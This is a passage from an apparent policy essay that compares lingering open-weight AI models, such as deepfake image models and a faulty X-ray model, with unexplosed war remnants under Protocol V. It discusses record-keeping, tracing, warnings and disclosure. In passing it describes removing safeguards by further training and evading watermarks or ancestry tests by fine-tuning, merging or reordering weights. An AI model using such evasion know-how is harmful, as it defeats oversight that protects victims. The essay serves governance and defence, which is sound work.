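Copying makes released AI models harder to clear than unexploded shells, because deleting a model from one site doesn't remove the copies elsewhere. Kamachee and colleagues report that when one hosting site banned models of real people in May 2025, users organised an archive and put more than 5,000 of the banned models on another platform. Some stayed up there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

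Exact copies of a model have the same faults, so a single good investigation can describe the faults in all of them. This is an advantage over shells, which fail individually, so deminers have to find and treat each one. But, as Tse and colleagues stress, a flaw in a model that many products depend on can make them all fail together.

The most serious difference is that a shell can injure a farmer who is only ploughing, while a deepfake exists because somebody decided to make it. That person's wrongdoing may reduce the responsibility of everyone involved earlier. Latent defects are more like shells, because a doctor who trusts the faulty X-ray model is as innocent as the farmer. The comparison with Protocol V therefore works best for latent defects and worst for deepfakes, but all the numbers above concern deepfakes and abuse images. Good evidence of lasting harm from undiscovered defects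 would make the comparison considerably stronger.

### Mines, booby-traps and malware

Writers on cyberwar have already compared harmful code with mines and booby-traps. Janicke (2018), in *Cyber peacekeeping is integral in an era of cyberwar*, observed that malware in the computers of hospitals or power plants can resist removal and prolong suffering after a conflict, as landmines do. He also noted that disarmament would be harder with code, because people can copy, hide and share it with almost no effort.

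The legal researcher Samuel White goes further in *Tripwires to Trojans* (2025), published by Articles of War, a site on military law. Protocol II of the same weapons convention defines a booby-trap as a device designed to kill or injure that "functions unexpectedly" when someone does something apparently safe. White argues that code can be such a device, since the drafters cared more about effects than mechanisms. An example would be an email attachment that looks like a medical form but cuts the power to life-support machines. White argues that states that use such code should therefore keep records of it and help remove it after the conflict, perhaps with a neutral body coordinating the work.

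White acknowledges the difficulties. A record of malware would list digital signatures and network addresses instead of map references, and states often classify that information. Removing the malware might expose weaknesses that a state wants to keep secret, and nobody may be able to prove who planted it.

Open-weight models are in some ways easier to identify and trace, because the developer usually puts its name on the release and anyone can check whether another file is an exact copy of the public one. But the legal definition White uses would exclude nearly all of them, because developers do not design image models or chatbots to kill or injure. The treaty's category of abandoned ordnance is more helpful because it depends on what the owner later did with the object.

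Malware can be disabled by repairing the weakness it exploits, but many AI models can't be stopped this way. Janicke points out that malware relies on a weakness in the victim's computer. If investigators publish the malware they find, software companies can repair the weakness, which makes every copy useless against an updated machine (although criminals may exploit the weakness first). A deepfake model needs only some photographs of the victim, so there is no weakness in her computer to repair.

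### Does an old model still matter when better ones exist?

Model weights don't degrade, but newer models surpass them. The main objection to pursuing old models is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models or tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. If everyone who might misuse a 2022 model can download a better one today, removing the old model will protect hardly anybody.

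The study by Hawkins and colleagues gives this objection some support, because people who make deepfakes evidently do switch quickly to better models. The newer of the two image-model families it examined came out in August 2024. By the end of the year, deepfake derivatives of that family had about 722,000 downloads on one hosting site, nearly as many as the 759,000 for derivatives of the older family, which had been available for over two years.

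But the objection applies only when the person causing the harm can choose another model. When the X-ray model misses a child's fracture, a better model is no help to her if her hospital does not use it. For latent defects, the right comparison is between the faulty copy and whatever the hospital would use instead.

Even for misuse, a newer model replaces an older one only if it is better for the abuser's purpose. Users who wanted adult content rejected the second generation of image models because it was filtered. If developers make their new models safer, the old unsafe ones become harder to replace, and their marginal risk goes up. A small old model can also be hard to replace because an abuser can run it at home, while a large new one may be available only from a company that can refuse.

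A common reply to the objection, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports, is that small increases add up. Suppose each release adds 3% to the risk that existed just before it. Any developer could call that negligible, but after twenty releases the risk would be about 80% higher. This happens partly because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such a baseline, so a developer that says its model adds little risk often has no figures to support the claim.

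This reply is a good reason for caution about the twenty-first release but a weaker reason for removing the first, because removing the first does not reduce the total if the later models can do everything it can.

The case for removing old models depends on assessing similar ones together. If ten models are equally good for making abusive images, removing one achieves almost nothing, because its users will move to the other nine. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, although removing all ten from the places where people easily find them might prevent a great deal of abuse. Determined abusers would still have their copies, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that many people who make fake intimate images are teenagers with little technical skill, whom small obstacles may deter. They cite research on digital piracy in which removing links to pirated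 material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone who searched harder could still find it. Piracy is only a rough guide, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, whereas a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. That difference may make obstacles more effective against deepfakes, or it may make people search harder.

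## Recording where models have gone and what harm they do

To take down a dangerous model or warn the people who use it, someone must first know which files contain it and where those files are. Deminers have the same problem with unexploded shells. Article 4 of Protocol V tries to solve it by requiring armies to keep records.

### What an army should write down

A state must record what explosive ordnance it uses or abandons, so that others can later clear it and teach civilians about the danger. Under the voluntary annex to the United Nations treaty, a good record covers the targets, munitions and probable duds of an attack, and the place, types and amounts of any stocks the army left behind. When the army passes the record on, it should add what deminers need to recognise and deal with the ordnance, such as its colour, shape and markings, a safe method of disposal, and any booby traps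 around an abandoned stock.

Once active hostilities end, the army should give the record "without delay" to whoever controls the land, directly or through a third party such as the United Nations. Organisations that clear munitions or run safety education can also ask for it.

Practice has lagged far behind. In 2012, the official who reviewed members' reports found "a low level of implementation of Article 4", according to ICRC's *Identifying and Addressing Challenges to Implementation of Article 4 of Protocol V* (2013), the record of an experts' meeting. Some governments had apparently misread the article, reporting that it did not apply to them because their own territory was uncontaminated, although it covers what their forces fire anywhere. Most of the experts thought that a state must set up its recording system in peacetime, but one insisted that the duty begins only once the state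 is fighting. Article 4 was still a main topic when members' experts met in September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties*.

Ireland built a system for recording its military's use of explosives. A working group consulted every part of the armed forces that uses them, tested a prototype with one brigade, and introduced an electronic form everywhere in 2011. Artillery was fairly easy to record because its computers already stored much of the data. Grenades were harder, because after a major engagement the army might know only how many had been used in a given map square. The colonel in charge also had to persuade soldiers that the extra work was worthwhile. He had a good argument based on the army's own interests, since the same records help it find out what happened when it hits the wrong target.

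### Late data in Lebanon, poor data in Kosovo

In the summer of 2006, Israel fired an estimated four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. These are bomblets that a rocket, shell or bomb scatters over a wide area. About a million failed to explode, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2025* (2025). Israel says it gave UN peacekeepers maps right after the ceasefire, but the UN centre that coordinated clearance called the maps "absolutely useless" and kept asking for exact coordinates, types and numbers.

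Human Rights Watch's *Clearance and Risk Awareness* describes the missing information as perhaps the biggest challenge for the clearance teams. But an Israeli platoon commander told the organisation that the rocket launchers' computers had stored the target coordinates, that each crew had also kept a handwritten log, and that military intelligence had collected all of these records after the fighting. A lawyer for the Israeli army maintained that the army had shared what it could within military limits.

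On 12 May 2009, Israel handed over its data on cluster bomb strikes in Lebanon, according to Trend's *Israel hands over Lebanon cluster bomb maps* (2009). By then, unexploded bomblets had killed at least 20 people and maimed nearly 200, according to UN News' *Israel hands over cluster bomb maps to UN force in Lebanon*. Mine Action Review reports that the data proved inaccurate. At the end of 2024, 4.67 square kilometres were still contaminated, mostly from 2006, and Lebanon has asked for until 2030 to finish clearing them. Bad records slowed the work, but so did a shortage of money, difficult terrain and renewed fighting. Israel did not breach Protocol V, since it had not joined and the treaty entered into force only after the war.

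In Kosovo, the data came much sooner but had gaps. After its 1999 bombing campaign, NATO gave the United Nations a list of 333 places where it had dropped cluster bombs. *Explosive Remnants of War* (Maslen, 2000) found that NATO had at first left one type of bomblet off its list of munitions, and that many bomblets lay a kilometre or more from the place indicated. *Unfinished Business* (Lisica and Maslen, 2016) described a new survey of the north. The surveyors had no NATO data for Boljetin, a community of about 350 people. They concluded that there had been two strikes there after hearing about explosions during a forest fire in 2007, bomblets that paragliders had seen from the air, and other local accounts.

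NATO's list showed where it had aimed, but deminers needed to know where the bomblets had landed. Even the aiming point can be unclear. At the ICRC meeting, an information specialist explained that an air force may log a target at take-off, on the way and after the strike, and that nobody had agreed which of these records to pass on. An AI developer has a similar problem on a larger scale, because it knows the page where it published a model but not where the copies have spread from there.

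Some states are reluctant to reveal how their fuses work. A clearance expert at the same meeting replied that deminers needed to know whether a fuse had a time delay, so that they could keep families from going home too early, but did not need its exact design. Likewise, a hospital needs to know that certain versions of an X-ray model miss fractures in small children, but it does not need the developer's trade secrets.

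### The same record for a model

A record for company A's image model, which ended up in a photo app and hurt E, could follow the munitions record fairly closely, but different people would have to supply its parts. In the table, B is the hobbyist who removed the safeguards, C is the platform and D is the firm behind the app.

| Munitions record | Counterpart for a model | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
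| Type, appearance and markings | Version, release date and a hash of the weight files | A for the original, B for the derivative |
| Areas targeted | Sites that host the files or run the model | A and C |
| Approximate number fired | Downloads from each site | C |
| Known and probable duds | Derivatives, and products built on them | B, C and D |
| State of readiness, booby traps | Known hazards, including the removal of safeguards | A, B and outside researchers |
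| Method of safe disposal | A corrected version, or advice on switching the model off | A and D |
| (none) | Incidents in which the model did harm | D, E and whoever E asks for help |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different one. The hospital can therefore check within minutes whether it has the faulty version of the X-ray model. But the hash doesn't help find derivatives, because each derivative has a new one, and anyone can disguise a copy by changing one weight.

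Armies may wait until fighting ends to share their records, but developers have no comparable reason to wait. A could record the version and its known hazards on the day of release, while the people who trained the model still work there. Someone other than A should also keep a copy, because a developer that goes bankrupt could lose both its staff and its files. A participant in the ICRC meeting raised a similar problem in Libya, where the soldiers who knew what Qaddafi's army had fired might be dead or in hiding after his defeat.

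### Asking the uploader

The easiest way to trace derivatives is to ask the people who upload them. C can include a field where B names the model B started from, and a program can then follow these declarations from one model to the next. This works as long as uploaders are honest and know where their model came from. B may prefer to leave the field blank because B has removed A's safeguards. Someone who later re-uploads B's version under a third name may not know that it came from A's model.

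Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use a model, and they also miss copies made outside the platform. If D copies the weights to a subcontractor, C's download count does not change.

Licences are an unreliable second paper trail. A developer can forbid certain uses and require everyone who passes the model on to repeat the prohibition, but the prohibition can get lost in re-uploaded derivatives. Tse and colleagues take this finding from a May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. A permissive licence on B's page therefore doesn't show that the original was permissive, and D may sincerely believe that it can use the model for something A prohibited.

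### Marks in the weights

A developer can also make the model itself identifiable. One way is to watermark the weights before release by adding a faint pattern of changes, too small to affect the output noticeably, that only the developer knows. To test a suspicious file, the developer measures how strongly its weights correlate with the pattern. For an unrelated model, the correlation should be close to zero, with chance typically producing a value of about one divided by the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights, that is roughly 0.00003, so even a very faint pattern stands out.

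To give a model a behavioural fingerprint, the developer trains it to produce a peculiar, fixed response to a secret phrase. A could then type the phrase into D's app and see whether the expected picture comes back, without needing access to D's files.

Changes to a model can erase both kinds of mark. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks meant for attributing a model's output became undetectable after people fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model, all of which ordinary users do for innocent reasons. Some patterns in the weights are much more durable, but even these are vulnerable to several kinds of change in combination. A stronger pattern would be more likely to survive, but it would also be easier to notice and more likely to harm the model's performance.

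A fingerprint also depends on secrecy. Once A reveals the phrase to prove its case against D, others can block the response. They could also train the same response into an unrelated model, which would then look like A's.

E has only a picture, not a model to test, but a developer or deployer can hide a mark in pictures too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can remove, forge or degrade such marks with fairly simple editing. If a model's weights are open, the user can also leave out the program that adds the mark, or train the mark away if it is part of the model. Forgery could be the worst of these problems for E, because a forged mark might send her after the wrong company.

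Few developers say they use any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of sixteen prominent open-weight model families as of October 2025. Ten were language or multimodal families, each the most downloaded 2025 release from a leading developer, and six were image or video families that people often use for deepfakes. The documentation for eight families mentioned keeping unsafe material out of the training data, but none of the sixteen mentioned watermarks, ancestry tests or any other method of tracing a model.

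The researchers point out that this does not prove the methods are absent. A developer might have good reason not to advertise a mark it doesn't want removed. But a mark that only the developer can read doesn't help a hospital checking its own software or a platform trying to screen uploads. And a developer can't add a mark to copies people have already downloaded.

### Reading ancestry from the weights

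Comparing two models' weights is a way to test whether one was derived from the other, and it needs no preparation by the developer. A model trained from scratch starts with random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights, even if they do the same job equally well. Fine-tuning usually shifts the weights only slightly, so B's version is far closer to A's original than any independently trained model would be. A statistical test can estimate how likely that closeness is to be a coincidence. Researchers have compared many models this way and reconstructed family trees from the weights alone.

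Casper and colleagues note that testing whether two models are independent takes little compute. More complicated families are harder to trace because most existing methods look for a single parent, and people increasingly merge models, for instance by averaging their weights. Suppose someone averages B's version with another hobbyist's model for painting landscapes. The result has two parents, and no established method can measure how much each contributed. Even knowing the exact contributions would not show whether the merged model makes fake nudes as readily as B's does.

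Distilled models are even harder to trace. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the output of an existing one. The new model can have a different internal structure and share no weights with the original, so comparing weights doesn't reveal the connection. A distilled version of the faulty X-ray model could learn its mistakes and overlook the same fractures, yet appear unrelated on this test. Comparing how the two models behave is more promising, and Casper and colleagues mention one new method that does so without access to the weights.

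People can also hide a model's ancestry on purpose. For example, they can reorder the units inside a network, which moves most of the weights to new positions without changing the output. A good test can account for this trick, but finding methods that withstand a determined opponent remains an open problem.

Checking each of the 3,192,960 models on Hugging Face in October against a hundred likely ancestors would take about 319 million comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 5.1 trillion. A program could skip many of the 319 million because the models have different shapes. The more than two thousand models that arrive on an average day would add about 200,000 comparisons a day. This seems feasible for a large platform that already stores the files, but it would be much harder for an outside researcher, who would have to download them.

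A large search also produces false matches. Suppose a faulty model has 500 descendants among those 3.2 million, and a test wrongly flags one unrelated model in a thousand. Even if the test finds every descendant, it will also flag about 3,200 unrelated models, more than six for each real descendant. A stricter test would flag fewer, but would miss some descendants. It is therefore better for someone to examine a matched model than to delete it automatically. Even a true descendant may be harmless, because further training may have corrected the fault.

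The UK government's AI Security Institute is fairly relaxed about these limits. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. The institute thinks the main barrier is likely to be getting platforms to build the methods in. That is probably right about most uploaders, who have nothing to hide, though it sounds optimistic given the list of unsolved problems. A check at upload that suggested the likely parent and asked the uploader to confirm it would fill many of the blank fields. It would not catch a careful B, although Tse and colleagues argue that even tracing that people can defeat makes anonymous misuse harder.

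### Recording the harm itself

Someone also has to find out what a model does in the places it has gone, and A cannot watch it there. Tse and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the American standards agency NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), on this lack of a central view. They suggest that developers look at indirect evidence. The operator of a closed service can see how people abuse it, and people probably try much the same with a comparable open model. Developers can also monitor the derivatives that people post publicly and share warnings with each other. This evidence may reveal kinds of misuse, but it will rarely identify a particular victim.

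The record needs reports from people who have been hurt. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw heavily on news stories. A story about E would probably name D's app, because that is what E saw, but not the weights behind it. D can identify the weights if it has logged which version it was running on which date. Without such logs, complaints about five apps look like five separate problems, even if all five apps run B's model.

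Latent defects make this link even more important. If one version of a model misses twenty fractures across nine hospitals, each miss looks like a doctor's mistake. Only someone who has all twenty reports and knows which version was used in each case would suspect the model. The reports still wouldn't show how often the model fails. Twenty misses would be an excellent record in ten million scans and a dreadful one in a thousand, and download counts don't show how many scans the model has read.

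Where no law requires D to report, D has an obvious reason to keep quiet. E has reasons too, since she may not want a permanent public entry about a fake nude picture of herself, and she shouldn't have to accept one. An incident record needs only the model version, the date, the kind of harm and perhaps the country, so it can omit her name and the picture.

### Tracking models without tracking people

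A record of who downloaded B's model is a list of people, most of whom may have done nothing wrong, whereas a record that D's app runs on B's model contains no information about the app's users. The UK AI Security Institute treats identifying models and gathering information about users as separate measures, the latter known in banking as "know your customer". Tse and colleagues observe that once the weights are public, gathering user information becomes a job for platforms and deployers, because users no longer have to go through the developer.

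Lists of users would have advantages. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because somebody knows who owns it. If C knew which hospitals had downloaded the X-ray model, it could write to all of them. The police might also want the names of people who downloaded a model that has little use except making images of child abuse.

But people have decent reasons to use software anonymously. A journalist may be searching leaked documents, and someone in a repressive country may be asking about a sexuality that is illegal there. Both can run a model at home so that no company learns what they asked, or that they asked at all. A list of downloaders could leak, or a government could demand it. Safety researchers may also want to hide their identity from a developer if they expect legal threats. According to Casper and colleagues, some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently promise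 legal protection to people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in the way.

The list would also be of limited use, because a person who plans to make abuse images can register under a false name or get the weights from an archive, as users did when one site banned models of real people. It would be most accurate for people with nothing to hide. For the great majority of models, the little information gained would not justify the loss of privacy. Identity checks make more sense for a small number of very dangerous models, where keeping out even some people could prevent a catastrophe. But even for those models, checks are much more useful before the weights are public, for example when a developer lets only approved users download a model. Once the weights are public, unregistered copies will soon be available elsewhere.

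Some methods for tracking models can also track the people who download them. A watermark can identify either a model or a particular copy of it. If C gave every downloader a copy with a slightly different mark, it could trace a leaked file back to an account. A rule that encourages watermarks could prevent this by requiring the same mark in every copy.

A user's claim to anonymity also depends on who they are. D sells a service to the public and could name the version it runs without exposing any customer. The hospital could do the same without releasing any patient's scan. Neither has much claim to anonymity on this point, and the people their models may hurt have a strong interest in knowing which version is in use. Someone running a model at home for private purposes has a much better claim. C could let that person choose to leave an address for safety warnings, which C would keep from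 A and use for nothing else.

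## Marking dangerous models and warning people

A list of addresses for safety warnings is useful only if somebody sends warnings that recipients can understand and act on. Article 5 of Protocol V covers warnings because people may have to live beside unexploded shells for years before anyone clears them.

### Signs, fences and lessons

Article 5 requires whoever controls an affected area to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians there. These precautions "may include" warnings, risk education, marking, fencing and monitoring, so a government has to do what is feasible but has some choice about how. The detailed advice is in the second part of the voluntary annex.

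The United Nations text distinguishes a warning from risk education. A warning is a prompt message, such as a radio announcement telling people to keep out of a certain orchard. Risk education usually lasts much longer and goes both ways. For example, villagers learn what a bomblet looks like and tell the authorities where they have seen one. The annex recommends moving from warnings to education as soon as possible, and reaching people who travel through an area as well as those who live there.

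Signs should use markings that local people already recognise. They should be visible, legible and durable, and clearly show which side of the boundary is dangerous. Somebody should be responsible for maintaining them. A fence with a missing sign can be worse than no fence, because people may assume the unmarked stretch is safe.

It is hard to establish how many injuries these measures prevent. Casualties tend to fall after a war, but the fall could have several causes, because the shelling stops, deminers clear land and teachers give safety lessons during the same years. Children who recognise a bomblet in a survey after a lesson may still pick one up. Some adults take the risk knowingly, because they need the crop or can sell the scrap metal. The best test would compare injuries in similar villages that received the programme at different times, but few people would want to delay a warning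 for the sake of a study. Protocol V has no provision for measuring the effect. The case for signs and lessons therefore rests largely on common sense, since they cost much less than clearance and can start long before it.

### What marking can mean for a model

Marking an AI model can mean several things, which reach different people, whereas a single sign on a fence can serve everyone who approaches a fixed hazard. A notice attached to the model, usually on its download page, informs people who are about to download it. A warning sent to deployers or the public is for people who already have the model or whom it may hurt. A label on a picture or text tells its audience that AI made it.

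In the running example, B might read a notice on A's page before modifying the image model. D, whose app already runs on B's version, would need a warning. A label could help people realise that the picture of E is fake. None of these can replace the others, so a law that requires only one may not help the people who need another.

### Model cards

The usual notice is a model card, a page where a developer describes what a model does, how to use it and its limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It recorded whether each model had a card, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids. It also searched the cards for words related to a standard list of AI risks.

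All but two of the models had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The researchers did not count Alibaba's published usage policy because neither the cards nor the licences for its Qwen models mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would raise the share to about 40%.

The more popular models in the sample were no better documented than the less popular ones. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many risk-related words a card contained, while who developed the model mattered much more. This suggests that demand from users does not push developers to write better cards. But the word count is a crude measure, because a card that mentions bias only to say nobody tested for it would score the same as one with a careful test report. The sample also contains only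 very popular models, so it doesn't show what the cards of the other three million or so are like.

Chae and colleagues also criticise many safety sections for relying on general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing what was tested or when the safeguards failed. Readers of such a card can't tell when the model becomes dangerous. To be useful, a notice about the faulty X-ray model would have to name the affected versions, the kind of fracture they miss, the age of the patients and a version that the hospital can safely use.

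Cards also work poorly for latent harm, because a developer normally writes the card at release, when nobody knows about the harm yet. A can edit its page later, but a hospital that downloaded the model three years ago has no reason to look at the page again. Warnings also get lost when B modifies A's model and re-uploads it, because B writes a new card and nothing makes B copy A's warnings into it.

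The researchers propose a standard safety card showing which earlier models a new one came from, how its developer trained its safeguards, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. They suggest that platforms could automatically copy this information to derivatives, and that developers could sign cards cryptographically so that others can detect changes. Platforms could also show safety information when people download a model, let users flag dangerous models, and restrict models that are repeatedly misused.

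A general objection to these measures is that compulsory disclosure often fails. Chae and colleagues cite a 2011 article by the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argued that legally required notices, such as privacy notices, help people little and impose real burdens. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who can use the information. That reply is fair for a hospital with its own computing staff but weaker for a two-person firm like D. It does not help with B, who understands the card and removes the safeguards anyway.

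### Changes and retirements that nobody announces

When a company runs a model as a service, it can change the model without its customers noticing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how well outsiders can follow such changes. They scored nine developers that offer their models as a service, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven companies that host other developers' models. One person answered 29 questions about each developer, using public documents and the access available to any customer. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores.

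The developers scored an average of 44% of the available points. Of the nine, seven published safety measurements and eight kept a public record of changes, but only two flagged the safety-relevant changes in it. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested. A model's name may not show that the model has changed. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

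These scores measure what companies disclose publicly, so a company with a low score hasn't necessarily misled anyone and may notify its customers privately. But a warning about one version of a model is of little use to customers who can't tell which version they have been using. People who rent open-weight models from a host also face this problem. Compression can change a model's behaviour, but only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed how much it had compressed each model. Another, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash, so customers can later check whether they are still getting the same files. The other hosts could adopt both practices.

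People can remain at risk when a company fixes a model without telling anyone. Suppose a company offers the X-ray model as a service, discovers the missed fractures and corrects the fault overnight. The next child gets a correct reading, but no hospital knows that it should recheck three years of old scans. Unlike destroying a shell, correcting the model does not end the harm, because the wrong diagnoses stay in patients' files.

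Retirement notices have a similar gap. Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired a model in September 2025 that Amazon kept serving until August 2026, and no public notice explained the difference. Companies retire models for many reasons, including cost, and nothing suggests that either of these was dangerous. But if one had been, a notice on the developer's site would not have reached the people using it through Amazon.

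The two researchers propose rules that would make a company's obligations depend on the size of a change. A large change in what a model can do or refuses to do would require new safety tests, while a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. If the company changed another part of the service, such as a filter, it would have to record this publicly within a fixed period. The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could learn to keep its scores steady on the official tests while its model changed in other ways. The researchers also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because six of the nine developers had terms of service that could restrict such testing, and the people best placed to discover a hazard may otherwise breach their contracts by looking for it.

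The proposal is mainly for models that companies run as a service, and the researchers leave open weights for later. D would have the opposite problem because downloaded weights do not change by themselves, even as people learn more about their faults.

### Labels on what a model makes

Labels are the only form of marking now covered by a detailed law. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate pictures, video, sound or text must mark the output in a form that software can read and ensure that people can detect it as artificial. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and to systems already on the market at that date since 2 December 2026. It is too early to know how many providers comply.

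According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider may use one marking technique or several, but must also provide a means of detecting the marks. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with those of other providers, as far as this is technically feasible. "Feasible" is a stricter standard here than in Protocol V. Under the guidelines it is judged objectively, regardless of the individual provider's resources, whereas a state under the treaty can largely judge for itself what help it is able to give. Fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the limit is whichever is lower, so if D has a turnover of €1 million, the most it could pay is €30,000.

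A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. It generally calls for both digitally signed information attached to the file and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is yet sufficient for most kinds of content, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which all publish open-weight models. Alibaba, whose models have the most derivatives, was not on the list, though a provider can comply without signing.

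In the running example, the duty falls almost entirely on D. The European Commission considers that Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not a model published on its own, so A is only encouraged to build in a mark. B also shares only weights, so the duty probably doesn't cover B either. D sells an app under its own name, which makes D a provider if the app is on the EU market, even though D is in another country. D may rely on a mark that A built into the model, but remains responsible if B's training has removed it. The user who makes the fake picture in private life has no duty under the Act to label it, even when posting it on social media, although other laws may well apply. A social network that spreads the picture is only "strongly encouraged" to preserve the mark.

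If D complies and the mark survives, E can show her school or employer that the picture is fake, which could matter a great deal to her. But the guidelines do not require providers to keep a full history of the content, so the mark need not record where the picture came from and may not lead her to A, B or even D. The mark also doesn't prevent the humiliation, because people can know that a picture is fake and still pass it around. Labels work much better against deception, such as a forged video of a politician, where the harm depends on viewers believing what they see.

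The rules are not retroactive, which limits their use against remnants. Nobody has to mark pictures made before 2 August 2026, and the old weights on people's disks will keep producing unmarked pictures for anyone who runs them.

### How a warning gets lost between A and E

Two years after releasing its image model, A learns that people are removing the safeguards with a few hours of further training and sharing the results. It decides to warn everybody affected. (Whether the ordinary law of negligence would oblige A to do so is a separate matter.)

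A posts a notice on its own page on C's platform. C could copy the notice to the page of every declared derivative, but B left the base-model field blank, so the notice does not appear on B's page. B could add it by hand but does not want to, because people download B's version for its missing safeguards. D downloaded that version eighteen months ago and has not returned to the page. Even if C has D's address, C does not know that a warning about A's model concerns D.

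Even if D gets the warning, it may conclude that the warning is about other people's versions if it is told only that people can remove the model's safeguards. D needs to be told that the version it is running has no safeguards, and that it should add a filter or switch models. Then D has to decide to spend the money, and may lose customers who liked the app as it was.

Losses add up quickly along a chain like this. If each of four steps succeeds 70% of the time, the warning works in only about 24% of cases: C connects the two pages, the message reaches the deployer, the deployer understands it, and the deployer acts on it. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be much lower where a modifier is hiding something.

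Shortening the chain would probably do more good than improving the wording. C, or a public body, could publish a list of hashes of model files with known hazards, and D's software could download the list and check its files against it. Neither D nor a hospital using the same list would have to reveal which models it runs. The list would miss any derivative that nobody had reported, and downloading it would require an occasional connection, which the cassava farmers' phones may not have. But it would reach deployers who never look at a model card, and it wouldn't need B's cooperation.

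None of this would usefully warn E. A farmer who knows a field is dangerous can stay out of it, but E can't avoid an app that somebody else uses on her photograph. D is the last person in the chain who could use the warning to prevent the harm. Something closer to risk education can help E, by teaching her that such apps exist, where to report a picture and how to get platforms to block it. Schools could teach this without naming any model. But a direct warning about the X-ray model works much as the treaty intends, because a doctor who hears of the fault can read the next child's scan more carefully.

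### Do warnings help abusers?

A sign on an abandoned ammunition store protects children, but it also shows thieves where to find explosives. Similarly, a public notice that a particular model readily makes sexual images of real people could lead abusers to that model, and explaining how its safeguards were removed would give them instructions.

How much this objection matters depends on what abusers already know. Uploaders often advertise missing safeguards, as with the "uncensored" image model that had over two million downloads, so abusers would learn very little from an official warning about that model. The objection is much stronger for a hazard nobody has noticed, for instance if a researcher discovers that an obscure old model gives unusually good help with making a toxin. But hardly anyone could exploit the knowledge that a model overlooks fractures in small children, so there is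 no good reason to delay that warning.

People who find flaws in ordinary software have long had the same problem, and many handle it by disclosing in stages. The finder first tells the software company privately. The company gets a limited time to prepare a fix, often around 90 days, and the finder then publishes the details whether or not the fix is ready. The deadline matters because a company that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. Once the details are public, users can learn that they need the fix, and other developers can avoid the same mistake.

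Delaying publication of the details works well for a model that a company runs as a service, since the company can correct the model for everyone before the details come out. A company that keeps quiet about a change to its filters for fear of revealing what the old ones let through could also record the change immediately and publish the details a few weeks later.

Delaying disclosure for 90 days achieves less with open weights, because many copies will still have the flaw afterward and full details could help abusers for years. It makes more sense to tell different groups different things. The finder could first alert the platforms and the companies that run the model for others, so that they can restrict it before it attracts attention. The finder could then tell known deployers which versions are affected and give them practical advice. The public notice could describe the danger and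 the remedy but not how to exploit the flaw, and for something like the toxin it might also have to omit the model's name.

While the model's name is secret, a deployer whom nobody knows about cannot check whether it is using that model. Secrecy also requires trust in whoever decides what to withhold, and Protocol V's exception for security interests is a discouraging precedent. An AI developer has a commercial reason to call an embarrassing fault too dangerous to publish. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the deadline and see the full details from the start.

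## Clearing: repair, withdrawal and prevention

A warning does not remove the hazard. Article 3 of Protocol V also requires whoever controls contaminated land to clear the explosive remnants, and it sets out the steps. For an AI model, the same steps can take a weekend or be impossible, depending mainly on who holds the weights.

### How deminers clear land

The steps in demining are to survey, set priorities, mark, clear and find the resources. GICHD describes the survey as a gradual narrowing. Teams first ask communities across the country where they think the danger lies, which can take a year or more. Technical surveyors then visit the suspected places to check whether anything is there and how far it extends. Without these visits, a country's map shows little more than where people fear danger, and it can greatly exaggerate the problem. This wastes deminers' time and discourages donors,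 who conclude that the job is too big to finish.

Surveyors in Ukraine will have to show that most of the suspected land is safe, so that deminers can concentrate on the rest. Even if the government had cleared its 158 square kilometres in a single year, clearing the whole suspected area at that pace would take more than 860 years. In early 2024, the World Bank estimated that dealing with the explosives would cost about $35 billion, roughly a fifth of Ukraine's GDP in 2023.

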